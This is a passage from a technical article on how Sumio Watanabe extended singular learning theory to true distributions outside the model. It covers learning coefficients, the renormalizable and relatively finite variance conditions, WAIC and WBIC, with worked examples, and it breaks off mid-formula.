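# Sumio Watanabe's extension of singular learning theory to true distributions outside the model

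## Up to 2009: the theory when the model contains the true distribution

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how accurate Bayesian learning is in models where many different parameters give the same probability distribution, such as neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, built the theory from the late 1990s with tools from algebraic geometry, which studies the solution sets of polynomial equations. His first theorems assume that some parameter of the model exactly reproduces the distribution that generated the data. This is seldom true of real data, and from 2009 Watanabe replaced the assumption with weaker ones. The later results reuse the definitions and most of the methods of the earlier ones.

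### Models, losses and four cases

A statistician observes n data points X_1, …, X_n, each an independent draw from an unknown true distribution q(x). A statistical model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w with d components. In a neural network, w is the list of all the weights. Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters, and multiplies it by the probability of the data given w. The posterior is this product, rescaled to integrate to one. The average of p(x|w) over the posterior is the predictive distribution, which is used to forecast the next data point.

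The expected log loss of a parameter w is L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx. It equals the entropy S of q(x), which does not depend on w, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(x) to p(x|w), ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x|w)] dx, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Let w_0 be a parameter that minimizes L(w), L_0 = L(w_0) the minimum loss, and p_0(x) = p(x|w_0) the optimal distribution. The log density ratio f(x,w) = log [p_0(x)/p(x|w)] is the loss of w on a single example x minus the loss of w_0 on it. Its average under q(x) is the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L_0.

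In *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, Watanabe (2009) separates whether the true distribution is realizable from whether it is regular for the model. It is realizable if some parameter gives exactly q(x), and unrealizable if none does. It is regular if w_0 is unique and the Hessian of L at w_0 (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite, so that the loss curves upward from w_0 in every direction. If either condition fails, it is singular. Normal models with variance fixed at ½ can produce all four combinations when the true distribution is normal with mean 0. The model's mean is either a single parameter w or a product ab of two parameters.

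| Case | Mean in the model | True variance | Excess loss K | First theory for Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable, regular | w | ½ | w² | Classical statistics |
| Realizable, singular | ab | ½ | a²b² | Watanabe, from 1999 |
| Unrealizable, regular | w | 1 | w² | Watanabe, 2009 |
| Unrealizable, singular | ab | 1 | a²b² | Watanabe, 2010 |

The order in the last column agrees with the account of earlier work in Watanabe (2010), *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*. The excess loss in these examples is the same whether or not the model contains the truth, so we cannot tell from its shape alone which case applies. The trouble that unrealizability causes must therefore come from how f(x,w) varies between data points.

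Neural networks become singular through redundancy. If the output weight of a hidden unit is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the function. If two units have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. In both cases, the equivalent parameters form lines or surfaces. For a network with one hidden layer, Watanabe states in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian of the loss at a true parameter, is singular if and only if a network with fewer hidden units could represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units also produces a second optimal parameter, but this is harmless when the optima are isolated and the loss curves upward in every direction around each, since the posterior has the same form around each. In deep learning the redundancy is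 severe. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that near a trained parameter the rank of the Hessian, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, is far below the number of parameters.

### Measuring the set of near-optimal parameters

In a regular model, the number of parameters d determines how fast learning proceeds. For singular models, Watanabe instead uses a measure based on volume. Let Vol(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks, Vol(ε) becomes proportional to ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, Vol(ε) shrinks slowly, so near-optimal parameters have more prior probability.

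The model with mean ab shows what this amounts to. Take a uniform prior on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. The condition a²b² ≤ ε means |ab| ≤ √ε, a cross-shaped region along the two axes, and integration gives its share of the square as

Vol(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model, also with two parameters, might have K = a² + b². Its near-optimal set is a disc with area πε, which is πε/4 of the square, so λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the cross fills about 5.6% of the square and the disc about 0.008%.

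Few models can be integrated this directly, so Watanabe uses the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. For any analytic function K(w) ≥ 0 (one that a convergent power series represents near each point), the theorem gives new coordinates u, possibly in several overlapping patches, in which K is a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The prior, multiplied by the stretching factor of the coordinate change, becomes a product of powers |u_1|^(h_1) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d) times a positive function. The crossing lines and surfaces where K = 0 become coordinate planes, so volumes can be computed one coordinate at a time. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it in one patch.

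The cross a²b² already has this form, and both of its ratios are 1/2, which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² needs the substitution a = u_1 and b = u_1u_2, which turns it into u_1²(1 + u_2²) with a stretching factor |u_1|. The ratio for u_1 is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and u_2 contributes nothing because 1 + u_2² is never zero. Different coordinate changes must give the same answer, as the web tutorial *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* illustrates. Its model mixes a standard normal distribution with a second one of weight a and mean μ, while the data are standard normal, and K is approximately ½a²μ². This is already in product form, but the tutorial applies the same substitution and still gets λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

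Small neural networks are harder to analyze. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe treats the function a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) when the true function is zero. The optimal parameters satisfy ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0. Resolving the singularities gives λ = 2/3 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with four parameters has λ = 2. For larger networks, he proved upper bounds on λ. If a network has 10 inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, and 5 hidden units are enough to represent the true function, then λ is at most 37.5. A regular model with the same number of parameters, 240, would have λ = 120.

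### Free energy and generalization loss

The free energy F_n is minus the log of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. Statisticians compare models by it, and a lower value is better. The generalization loss G_n is the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on new data. Watanabe's central theorem for the realizable case is

F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term,

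where L_n(w_0) is the average loss of the optimal parameter on the n observed points.

The volume calculation explains the form. Apart from the factor that gives the term nL_n(w_0), the marginal likelihood is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) under the prior. The exponential is close to one where K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible where K(w) is far above it. The integral therefore behaves like Vol(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives the two middle terms. In a regular model they reduce to (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing among models. With 10,000 data points, the penalty is 9.2 for the bowl above and 2.4 for the cross.

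The average generalization loss is the average increase in free energy when one more data point arrives. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, the result is

E[G_n] = L_0 + λ/n + smaller terms.

That step assumes that the generalization loss has a regular expansion in n, which Watanabe made a condition of the early theorem. Watanabe (2006) states the limit without this assumption in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, under somewhat stronger conditions. If the prior is positive everywhere, λ is at most d/2, so singularities make Bayesian prediction better than expected from the parameter count. But Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at the singularities, gives a λ of at least d/2.

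In practice nobody knows λ, because it depends on q(x). *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) avoids the need to know it by using a second constant, the singular fluctuation ν, which is half the limiting value of the posterior variance of the log likelihood, summed over the data. The average training loss is L_0 + (λ − 2ν)/n, which is 2ν/n less than the generalization loss. A statistician can compute the summed posterior variance from the data alone and estimate the generalization loss by adding this variance, divided by n, to the training loss. This is the idea behind WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion.

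The free energy argument replaced the excess loss on the observed data by its average K(w), a step that geometry alone does not justify. Near the optimum, both the excess loss and its random error tend to zero, a difficulty that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, describes as a limit of the form 0/0. Watanabe's proof divides the random error by √K(w) and requires the quotient to stay bounded. Fluctuations that shrink as fast as √K(w) can shift the free energy only by a bounded amount, but if they shrink more slowly, noise can outweigh the excess loss at near-optimal parameters, and the volume count no longer determines the free energy. Realizability guarantees the faster rate. In later work, an explicit condition called relatively finite variance guarantees it instead.

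### How strict the assumption was

Realizability in these theorems means exact equality. The 2007 paper requires that q(x) = p(x|w) for at least one parameter w. For regression, *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2009) requires a parameter that gives the true regression function, and assumes normal noise. A network of tanh units therefore meets the condition only if the true function is itself a sum of tanh units, with no more units than the network has.

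Watanabe's proofs in this period still assumed that the model contains q(x), though his wording can hide this. In his 2007 abstract, he presented the formulas as valid for any true distribution, and in the preface to his book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), he promised predictions of generalization error without any knowledge of the true distribution. Users of the formulas indeed need not know q(x) or what kind of singularity they face. But in June 2009, Watanabe wrote that his earlier papers had covered the realizable singular case and that it was unclear whether the formulas held beyond it.

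Watanabe's 2007 simulations suggested that WAIC might also work when the model does not contain the true distribution. He compared six models of increasing size. For the third, the theoretical average generalization error was 0.0270, the simulated error was 0.0284, and WAIC averaged 0.0251. He listed no theoretical value for the two smallest, whose errors of 6.215 and 3.013 are far too large for models that contain the true distribution. WAIC was still close to these errors, averaging 6.214 and 2.994. These results came from a single family of models and were not backed by a proof.

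Watanabe's paper on algebraic information geometry did give an upper bound on the free energy for true functions outside a network. For each number k of hidden units up to the full K, it adds a penalty λ(k) log n to a term proportional to n times the error of the best k-unit approximation, and takes the smallest sum. At moderate n, a small k gives the smallest sum, and the penalty is low. As n grows, the approximation error dominates, and if every added unit improves the fit, the minimum moves to k = K, where λ(K) is d/2. In the limit, the bound therefore gives no improvement over a regular model.

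### True parameters close to a singularity

Watanabe and Shun-ichi Amari, a neuroscientist and mathematician at RIKEN, had already found the ideal case too narrow in another respect. They begin their 2002 conference paper, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine when the True Parameters*, by remarking that a finite model seldom contains the true distribution completely. The journal version is *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (Watanabe and Amari, 2003).

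Their model predicts y as a·f(b,x) plus normal noise, where b has N components. The true function is (a_0/√n)·f(b_0,x), so it moves towards the singular set a = 0 as the sample grows, and its Kullback–Leibler distance from that set is proportional to 1/n. At this distance, the data are barely enough to distinguish the true function from the simpler model. The setting remains realizable, because a = a_0/√n and b = b_0 reproduce the true function exactly at every n.

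For functions f that are linear in b, Watanabe and Amari computed the coefficient of 1/n in the generalization loss and compared it with N/2, the value for the equivalent regular model. (Their coefficients are twice as large as those given here because they divide by 2n.) The coefficient is 1/2 on the singularity and approaches N/2 far from it, but it can exceed N/2 in between. With N = 2 it does so once the scaled distance |a_0|‖b_0‖ passes 2.8, and with N = 3 it does so between 3.8 and 6.8. They state that with N of four or more the coefficient is always below N/2, but the evidence in the conference paper is limited to numerical curves for N = 4, 5 and 6 and an expansion for large distances.

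Watanabe and Amari also found that near a singularity the training loss is no longer as far below L_0 as the generalization loss is above it, so the classical correction to the training loss fails there. The mixture tutorial shows the same effect of a nearby singularity in a simulated sample of 100 data points, with a true weight of 0.5 and a true mean of 0.3. The model is regular in the limit, yet the posterior still stretches along the line μ = 0. A single λ for each true distribution cannot describe such intermediate samples. Watanabe and Amari's calculation did not cover the harder case, in which no parameter reproduces q(x) at any sample size.

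## 2009–2010: the first results for a true distribution outside the model

In June 2009, Watanabe dropped the realizability assumption for regular models, using little more than calculus and the central limit theorem. In January 2010, he turned to singular models, which required a new condition.

### Regular models

For regular models, Watanabe showed that two d × d matrices determine the average losses. J is the Hessian of the expected loss L at w_0. I is the average, under q(x), of the gradient of log p(x|w) at w_0 multiplied by its own transpose, and it measures how much the gradient varies from one data point to the next. The two constants of the theory are

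λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the model contains the true distribution, I equals J and ν is also d/2. Otherwise the matrices generally differ.

I and J matter because they determine both the sampling error and the width of the posterior. The best-fitting parameter varies from sample to sample around w_0 with covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, while the posterior for a single sample has covariance J⁻¹/n. The two covariances are equal when I = J, but if I is larger, the posterior is narrower than the actual spread of the best-fitting parameter across samples.

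For example, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is normal with mean w and variance 1. Then w_0 = 0 and J = 1. The gradient of log p(x|w) at w = 0 is x, so I is the average of x², which is 4. Hence λ = 1/2 and ν = 2. The average generalization loss is L_0 + 0.5/n and the average training loss is L_0 − 3.5/n, so the gap between them is 4/n. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) corrects the training loss by adding the number of parameters divided by n, which here is only 1/n.

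This model is simple enough to check the same three figures by hand. With a flat prior, the predictive distribution is normal, centered on the sample mean, with variance 1 + 1/n, and inserting it into the log loss gives the figures. Maximum likelihood, which predicts with the single best-fitting parameter, has an average generalization loss of L_0 + 2/n. Bayesian prediction has a lower average loss here because its predictive distribution is slightly wider than any distribution in the model, and the true distribution is wider still. If the true variance were below 1, maximum likelihood would have the lower average loss.

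Kei Takeuchi had derived the correction tr(IJ⁻¹)/n for maximum likelihood in 1976. Watanabe proved that the posterior variance of the log likelihood, summed over the data, converges to the same trace. Takeuchi's formula requires the inverse of J, which does not exist in a singular model, but the posterior variance is defined in every case. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), Watanabe showed that the deviance information criterion, a popular Bayesian alternative, does not match the generalization loss when a regular model does not contain the true distribution. In the example above, its average is L_0 − 2.5/n, which is 3/n too low.

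The journal version of the regular result, *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for an Unrealizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2010), concludes in its abstract that the equations are "always applicable without any condition on the unknown true distribution". This claim was too strong, since no proof yet covered true distributions that are both unrealizable and singular. The month the paper was published, Watanabe gave a talk on this case, *On the Relation between Asymptotic learning Curve and Renormalizability in Learning Theory* (2010). In its abstract, the usual law depends on a condition.

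### The renormalizable condition

Assume that all optimal parameters give the same distribution p_0(x), and write D(p_0‖p_w) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_0(x) to p(x|w). Watanabe calls the pair of true distribution and model renormalizable if there are positive constants A and ε such that

K(w) ≥ A · D(p_0‖p_w) whenever D(p_0‖p_w) ≤ ε.

Under this condition, a distribution that differs from p_0(x) must also predict the real data worse, by a proportionate amount. Near the optimum, the variance of f(x,w) across data points is roughly proportional to the divergence, so the condition keeps this noise in proportion to the excess loss. Watanabe took the name from physics, where a system is renormalizable if some change of scale reveals a universal law.

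Every realizable case satisfies the condition with A = 1, because p_0(x) is q(x) and so K(w) equals the divergence. Regular cases also satisfy it, because near w_0 the divergence is at most a constant times the squared distance from w_0, and K(w) is at least another constant times that squared distance. The condition can fail only when the true distribution is both unrealizable and singular, and it holds in some of those cases too.

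### From the condition to a Gaussian process

The proof first converts the divergence into an average of f². By definition p(x|w) = p_0(x) exp(−f(x,w)), and both densities integrate to one. Hence

D(p_0‖p_w) = ∫ p_0(x) [f(x,w) + exp(−f(x,w)) − 1] dx.

The function t + e^(−t) − 1 is never negative and is close to t²/2 near zero. For small |t| it is therefore at least Bt² for some positive B. Together with the renormalizable condition, this gives

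K(w) ≥ AB ∫ p_0(x) f(x,w)² dx.

The last step requires f to stay bounded. When |t| is at most 1, B = 0.36 works. But the ratio of t + e^(−t) − 1 to t² falls to 0.09 at t = 10 and to 0.01 at t = 100, so no single B works for all t. Large values of t arise at data points where p(x|w) is far below p_0(x). Watanabe states the inequality only for |t| < ε and does not treat larger values. He was more careful in his 2007 proof for the realizable case, where he applied a bound of this kind only to data points with |f| below a fixed level, which is enough for the division described next. He assumed separately that the largest values of |f| have finite moments. Realizable and regular cases satisfy the renormalizable condition automatically, but the bound on the average of f² also needs some control of extreme values.

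Resolution of singularities now supplies coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which K is a product of even powers, abbreviated u^(2k). In these coordinates f is a power series whose coefficients are functions of x. Take the simplest case, K = u² with one coordinate. If the series for f began with a term c(x) that did not contain u, the average of f² would tend to the average of c² as u went to zero. The bound forces that average to vanish like u², so c must be zero and f must contain a factor u. The same reasoning in several coordinates gives

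f(x,g(u)) = u^k a(x,u),

where a(x,u) is again analytic in u. Since u^k is the square root of K up to sign, this is the division by √K(w) on which the realizable theory relied. Resolution alone cannot deliver it, because Hironaka's theorem simplifies K and takes no account of f.

The excess loss of w summed over the n data points then becomes

Σ f(X_i,w) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u), with ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(X_i,u)].

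The average of a(x,u) under q(x) is u^k, so ξ_n(u) is a sum of independent terms with mean zero, divided by √n. By a version of the central limit theorem for random functions, ξ_n(u) converges to a Gaussian process ξ(u), a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The limit also exists where K = 0, because the division has removed the 0/0 there.

### The resulting laws

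Let t = n u^(2k), the excess loss multiplied by n. Where u^k is positive, the likelihood of w relative to the optimum is then exp(−t + √t ξ(u)), which no longer contains n. The prior volume contributes t^(λ−1) and an overall factor n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of this overall factor is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, the same as in the realizable case. Watanabe (2012) later restated this result in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The only change is that K now measures loss above L_0, which is higher than the entropy of the true distribution.

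The average losses follow from two integrations by parts. Integrating over t shows that the posterior mean of t is λ plus half the posterior mean of √t ξ(u). Integrating over the Gaussian process shows that √t ξ(u), averaged over the posterior and over data sets, equals 2ν, the limiting posterior variance of log p(X_i|w) summed over the data. A single parameter drawn at random from the posterior therefore has an average loss of L_0 + (λ + ν)/n on new data and L_0 + (λ − ν)/n on the training data. The predictive distribution averages over such parameters, which lowers each loss by half the posterior variance, or ν/n. This gives the same formulas as in the realizable case, L_0 + λ/n for the average generalization loss and L_0 + (λ − 2ν)/n for the average training loss, with errors smaller than 1/n. These formulas are for ordinary Bayesian learning, where β = 1. Watanabe's general versions raise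 the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, and ν also affects the generalization loss when β is not 1.

The learning coefficient λ depends only on K and the prior, while ν also depends on how f varies between data points. In the example with true variance 4, K(w) is w²/2, the same as if the true variance were 1. The average generalization loss exceeds L_0 by 0.5/n in both cases, but ν is 2 when the true variance is 4 and 1/2 when it is 1. The wrong variance in the model raises L_0 and widens the gap between training and generalization loss, but doesn't change λ. Watanabe noted that the values of λ and ν were still unknown for true distributions that are unrealizable and singular.

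### Two normal models in the plane

Two small models show how the condition can hold or fail. In both, the true distribution is the standard normal distribution in the plane, centered at the origin. Each model consists of normal distributions with the same variances as the true distribution, but with means on a curve that misses the origin. The expected loss is a constant plus half the squared distance from the mean to the origin. In both models the mean nearest the origin is (0, 1), so L_0 = log 2π + 3/2.

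A model with mean (ab, 1) satisfies the condition. Its log density ratio is f = a²b²/2 − abx, where x is the first coordinate of the data point. Under the true distribution, the average of f is K = a²b²/2 and the average of f² is a²b² + a⁴b⁴/4, so the ratio of the second to the first stays close to 2 near the optimum. The division also works, because ab is a factor of f. The optimal parameters again form a cross, and all of them give the same distribution.

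Watanabe's counterexample has the mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), with one parameter a. The squared distance from the origin is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = 1 + a⁴, so K = a⁴/2. The log density ratio is

f = −ax − h(a)y + a⁴/2, where h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1,

and h(a) is close to −a²/2. The average of f² is therefore about a². At a = 0.1 it is 200 times K, at a = 0.01 it is 20,000 times K, and no constant can bound the ratio. The divergence from p_0 is about a²/2, so the renormalizable condition fails as well. K is already a single even power and leaves nothing to resolve. To be divisible by √K, f would need a factor a², but its leading term −ax has only one factor a.

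The difference comes from the geometry of the means. In the passing model, they lie on the straight line at height 1, which touches the unit circle only at (0, 1). In the failing model, they follow the circle very closely. At a = 0.3, the failing model's mean has moved about 0.3 from the optimum, but its distance from the origin has grown only from 1 to 1.004, compared with 1.044 for the same sideways shift on the straight line. The failing model thus contains distributions that are easy to tell apart yet almost equally wrong. With a finite sample, which of them fits best depends largely on chance.

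### How fast the failing model learns

Let ξ be √n times the sample mean of the first coordinate, which has a standard normal distribution. Up to smaller terms, the excess loss of a summed over the data is

n a⁴/2 − √n a ξ.

It is lowest at a* = (ξ/2)^(1/3) n^(−1/6), where it equals −(3/2)(ξ/2)^(4/3) n^(1/3). With a million data points and ξ = 1, a* is still about 0.08. The noise therefore makes some parameters fit the sample better than the optimal one by an amount that grows with n, which adds a term of order −n^(1/3) to the free energy.

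The posterior concentrates around a*, with a variance of 1/(6n a*²), which is of order n^(−2/3). Two effects of this order determine the generalization loss. Since a* is not the optimum, a single distribution at a* has an average excess loss of 0.165 n^(−2/3). But the predictive distribution averages over means on a curved arc, and this average lies inside the arc, closer to the origin, which lowers the loss by 0.330 n^(−2/3) on average. The average generalization loss is therefore L_0 − 0.165 n^(−2/3), so Bayesian prediction does slightly better than the best single distribution in the model.

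Watanabe's preprint has the same exponents but appears to omit a factor of 2^(−4/3) from its constant Q. The correct value is the average of (ξ/2)^(4/3), about 0.330, whereas the preprint's formula gives 0.831. The table uses the corrected value and, for the passing model, a uniform prior for a and b between −1 and 1.

| Average, to leading order | Mean (ab, 1) | Mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
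| Generalization loss minus L_0 | 0.5/n | −0.165 n^(−2/3) |
| Training loss minus L_0 | −0.5/n | −0.824 n^(−2/3) |
| Summed posterior variance | 1 | 0.659 n^(1/3) |
| Free energy minus nL_n(w_0) | ½ log n | −0.495 n^(1/3) |

Based on K = a⁴/2 alone, the volume of near-optimal parameters gives λ = 1/4. At a million data points, this predicts a free energy term of +3.5, but the actual leading term averages about −49. The singular fluctuation ν does not exist in this model because the summed posterior variance grows without limit.

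Research on non-Bayesian learning supports the exponent. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) describes the Bernstein condition, which bounds the average squared excess loss by a constant times a power of the average excess loss. With power 1, the condition closely resembles Watanabe's bound on f², and according to the paper it ensures fast learning for bounded losses even when the best possible decision is outside the model. For a power b between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) gives the rate n^(−1/(2−b)). In the failing model, the average of f² is proportional to K^(1/2), so b = 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). This is a check on the exponent and not a second proof, because the log loss of a normal model is unbounded.

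The relation behind WAIC still holds, since the generalization loss exceeds the training loss by 0.659 n^(−2/3), which is exactly the summed posterior variance divided by n. Watanabe derived it by expanding a generating function to second order. The derivation requires only that the third-order terms and the effect of one more data point be small compared with n^(−2/3). He suspected that a more general law covers both kinds of model, but left the general nonrenormalizable case open.

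The counterexample depends on the exact position of the true distribution. If its center moves from the origin to (0, δ), the loss near a = 0 differs from its value at a = 0 by about a⁴/2 + δa²/2. If δ is positive, the model is regular, with I = 1 and J = δ. If δ is negative, there are two optimal distributions, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) finds a free energy term of order √n in such cases. The condition thus fails at δ = 0, the boundary between a regular model and one with two optima. But a true distribution just on the regular side is hardly easier to learn from. With δ = 0.01, ν is 50 and the gap between training and generalization loss is eventually 100/n, but the a² term dominates only when n is well above 1/δ³, or one million.

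## 2010–2022: relatively finite variance, the 2018 book and its limits

Watanabe soon replaced the renormalizable condition with a simpler one. In his 2010 paper on WAIC and cross-validation, Watanabe assumed that there are positive constants c and ε such that

K(w) ≥ c ∫ q(x) f(x,w)² dx whenever K(w) ≤ ε.

Watanabe made the same assumption in the paper that introduced WBIC, which he finished in 2012 and published in 2013. The inequality had no name in either paper. In his textbook *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), he calls it relatively finite variance and requires it for all parameters, including those far from the optimum. On a closed and bounded parameter set, this wider requirement adds no restriction, because away from the optimum K(w) stays above ε and the average of f² is bounded. The name is accurate because the variance of f is the average of f² minus K², and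 K² is negligible compared with K near the optimum.

The book derives the losses by finding the optimal parameters, checking the condition, and only then expanding the free energy. The check requires knowing q(x), so a statistician who has only data cannot carry it out. Regular and realizable cases pass automatically, as they did under the 2010 condition. The condition has since become so standard that *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) uses "singular" only for models that are not regular but satisfy it, which leaves models that fail it neither regular nor singular.

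### When the two wordings agree

The renormalizable condition compares K(w) with the divergence D(p_0‖p_w), which is an average under p_0(x). Relatively finite variance compares K(w) with the average of f² under q(x), the distribution that generates the data. The two conditions are equivalent if f is bounded near the optimum and the ratio q(x)/p_0(x) lies between two positive constants, because the divergence is then within constant factors of the average of f² under p_0, which is within constant factors of the average under q. These requirements are not necessary, since q/p_0 equals exp(½ − y) in the two planar models above, which is unbounded, yet in each model the two conditions either both hold or both fail.

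Relatively finite variance can hold without the renormalizable condition if the model gives probability to outcomes that never occur. Suppose the data are 1 or 2, each with probability ½, while the model also allows 3 and 4. The model's probabilities are ¼(1 − w⁴) for each of 1 and 2, ¼(1 + w⁴ + w) for 3, and ¼(1 + w⁴ − w) for 4. The optimum is w = 0. Near it, K is about w⁴ and the divergence from p_0 is about w²/4, so the renormalizable condition fails. But the average of f² under q is only about w⁸, so relatively finite variance holds.

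The usual law also holds. Every possible data point has the same f, so there is no noise, and the free energy grows as ¼ log n, as the volume calculation predicts. The later wording gives the right answer here because only differences that show up in the data can disturb the posterior.

### Essential uniqueness

Under relatively finite variance, all optimal parameters give the same distribution, a property called essential uniqueness. If w_1 and w_2 are optimal and g(x) = log [p(x|w_1)/p(x|w_2)], then the average of g under q is L(w_2) − L(w_1) = 0. The condition then gives 0 ≥ c ∫ q(x) g(x)² dx, so g must be zero wherever data can occur.

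Essential uniqueness does not imply the variance bound. The failing planar model has a single optimal parameter, a = 0, and therefore a single optimal distribution, yet its average of f² is about a² while K is only a⁴/2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) lists essential uniqueness and the variance bound as separate requirements, but the variance bound implies essential uniqueness.

### WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

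Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each data point from the posterior based on the other n − 1 points and averages the log losses. WAIC needs only one posterior. Watanabe proved that the two are nearly the same number, using the function

T(α) = (1/n) Σ log E_w[p(X_i|w)^α],

where E_w is the average over the posterior for all n points. The training loss is −T(1). Removing X_i from the data means dividing the posterior by p(X_i|w) and rescaling it, and it follows that the cross-validation loss is exactly T(−1). WAIC is −T(1) + T″(0), since T″(0) is the summed posterior variance divided by n. When T is expanded around α = 0, the two agree through the third order, and they differ by about one twelfth of the fourth derivative.

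Relatively finite variance determines how small that derivative is, because it guarantees the factorization f = u^k a(x,u) from the earlier proof. Since the posterior keeps n u^(2k) bounded, f is of order 1/√n for typical posterior parameters. The fourth derivative is then of order 1/n², and so is the gap between WAIC and cross-validation. The argument does not use realizability, but it does assume a closed and bounded parameter set, an f that is analytic in w, finite moments of f up to the eighth order (the sixth for WBIC), and independent data points. If an experimenter fixes the inputs of a regression in advance, WAIC still estimates the loss at those inputs, but cross-validation does not.

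Neither criterion follows the generalization loss from sample to sample. Under the same assumptions, the excess of G_n over L_0 and the excess of WAIC over L_n(w_0) add up to 2λ/n, with a smaller error. When one is high, the other is low. The earlier example with true variance 4 and model variance 1 shows why. If the sample mean is x̄, then

G_n ≈ L_0 + x̄²/2 − 1.5/n and WAIC ≈ L_n(w_0) − x̄²/2 + 2.5/n.

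A sample mean far from zero worsens prediction, but it also makes the fitted model look better on the sample. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, called this a disadvantage of both criteria. He proposed instead averaging a leave-one-out loss on half of the data with the prediction loss on the other half. In a simulation with 8 × 8 matrices of true rank 2 and a model of rank 6, the new estimator's root mean square error was 0.039, compared with 0.049 for WAIC.

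That model contains the true distribution. So does the model in the 2010 paper's simulation, where a network with three hidden units learns from data generated by a network with one. For true distributions that are both unrealizable and singular, these papers support WAIC only with a proof.

### WBIC

WBIC estimates the free energy, which takes a lot of computation to calculate directly. Watanabe defines WBIC as the average of nL_n(w), the total training loss of a parameter w, over a posterior flattened by raising the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n. At n = 10,000, β is about 0.11.

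The choice of β comes from the function F(β), minus the log of the marginal likelihood computed with the likelihood raised to the power β. F(0) is zero, F(1) is the free energy, and the derivative F′(β) is the average of nL_n(w) at that β. By the mean value theorem, F′ must equal the free energy at some β between 0 and 1. There is only one such value, since F′ decreases as β grows. Watanabe proved that this value times log n tends to 1. Under relatively finite variance,

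WBIC = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n + U_n √(λ log n / 2) + a bounded random term,

where U_n has mean zero and converges to a normal random variable. The first two terms are those of the free energy. Computing the average at two values of β also gives an estimate of λ, because the difference between the averages, divided by the difference between the values of 1/β, converges to λ. Later estimates for trained networks start from the same kind of average.

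Realizability still helps limit the noise. In the realizable case, the average of a(x,u)² is exactly 2 wherever K = 0, and Watanabe deduces that the variance of U_n is less than 1. Relatively finite variance alone guarantees only that this average is at most 1/c, so the same proof bounds the variance by 1/(2c), which can be far above 1.

The difference appears in a normal model with mean w² and variance 1. If the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², then K = w⁴/2 and λ = 1/4 for every σ², but the variance of U_n is 0.457σ² in the limit. It is 0.457 in the realizable case, σ² = 1, and 1.83 when σ² = 4. For σ² = 4 and n = 10,000, the U_n term has a standard deviation of about 1.45, compared with 2.30 for the penalty λ log n that WBIC is meant to capture. The term vanishes in many models, including all regular models and the model with mean ab.

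Realizability also makes models easier to compare. Two models that contain q(x) have the same optimal distribution, so nL_n(w_0) cancels when we subtract their free energies. If neither contains q(x), their optimal distributions usually differ. The total losses of these distributions on a sample then differ by a random amount of order √n, even if their expected losses are equal.

### Several optimal distributions

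The same random difference can arise within one model. Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe study this case in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. They assume a finite number of optimal distributions and divide the parameters into regions, one for each, in which relatively finite variance holds. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the regions' contributions, and the region whose optimal distribution happens to fit the sample best dominates it. The average free energy is therefore

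E[F_n] = nL_0 − μ√n + terms of order log n,

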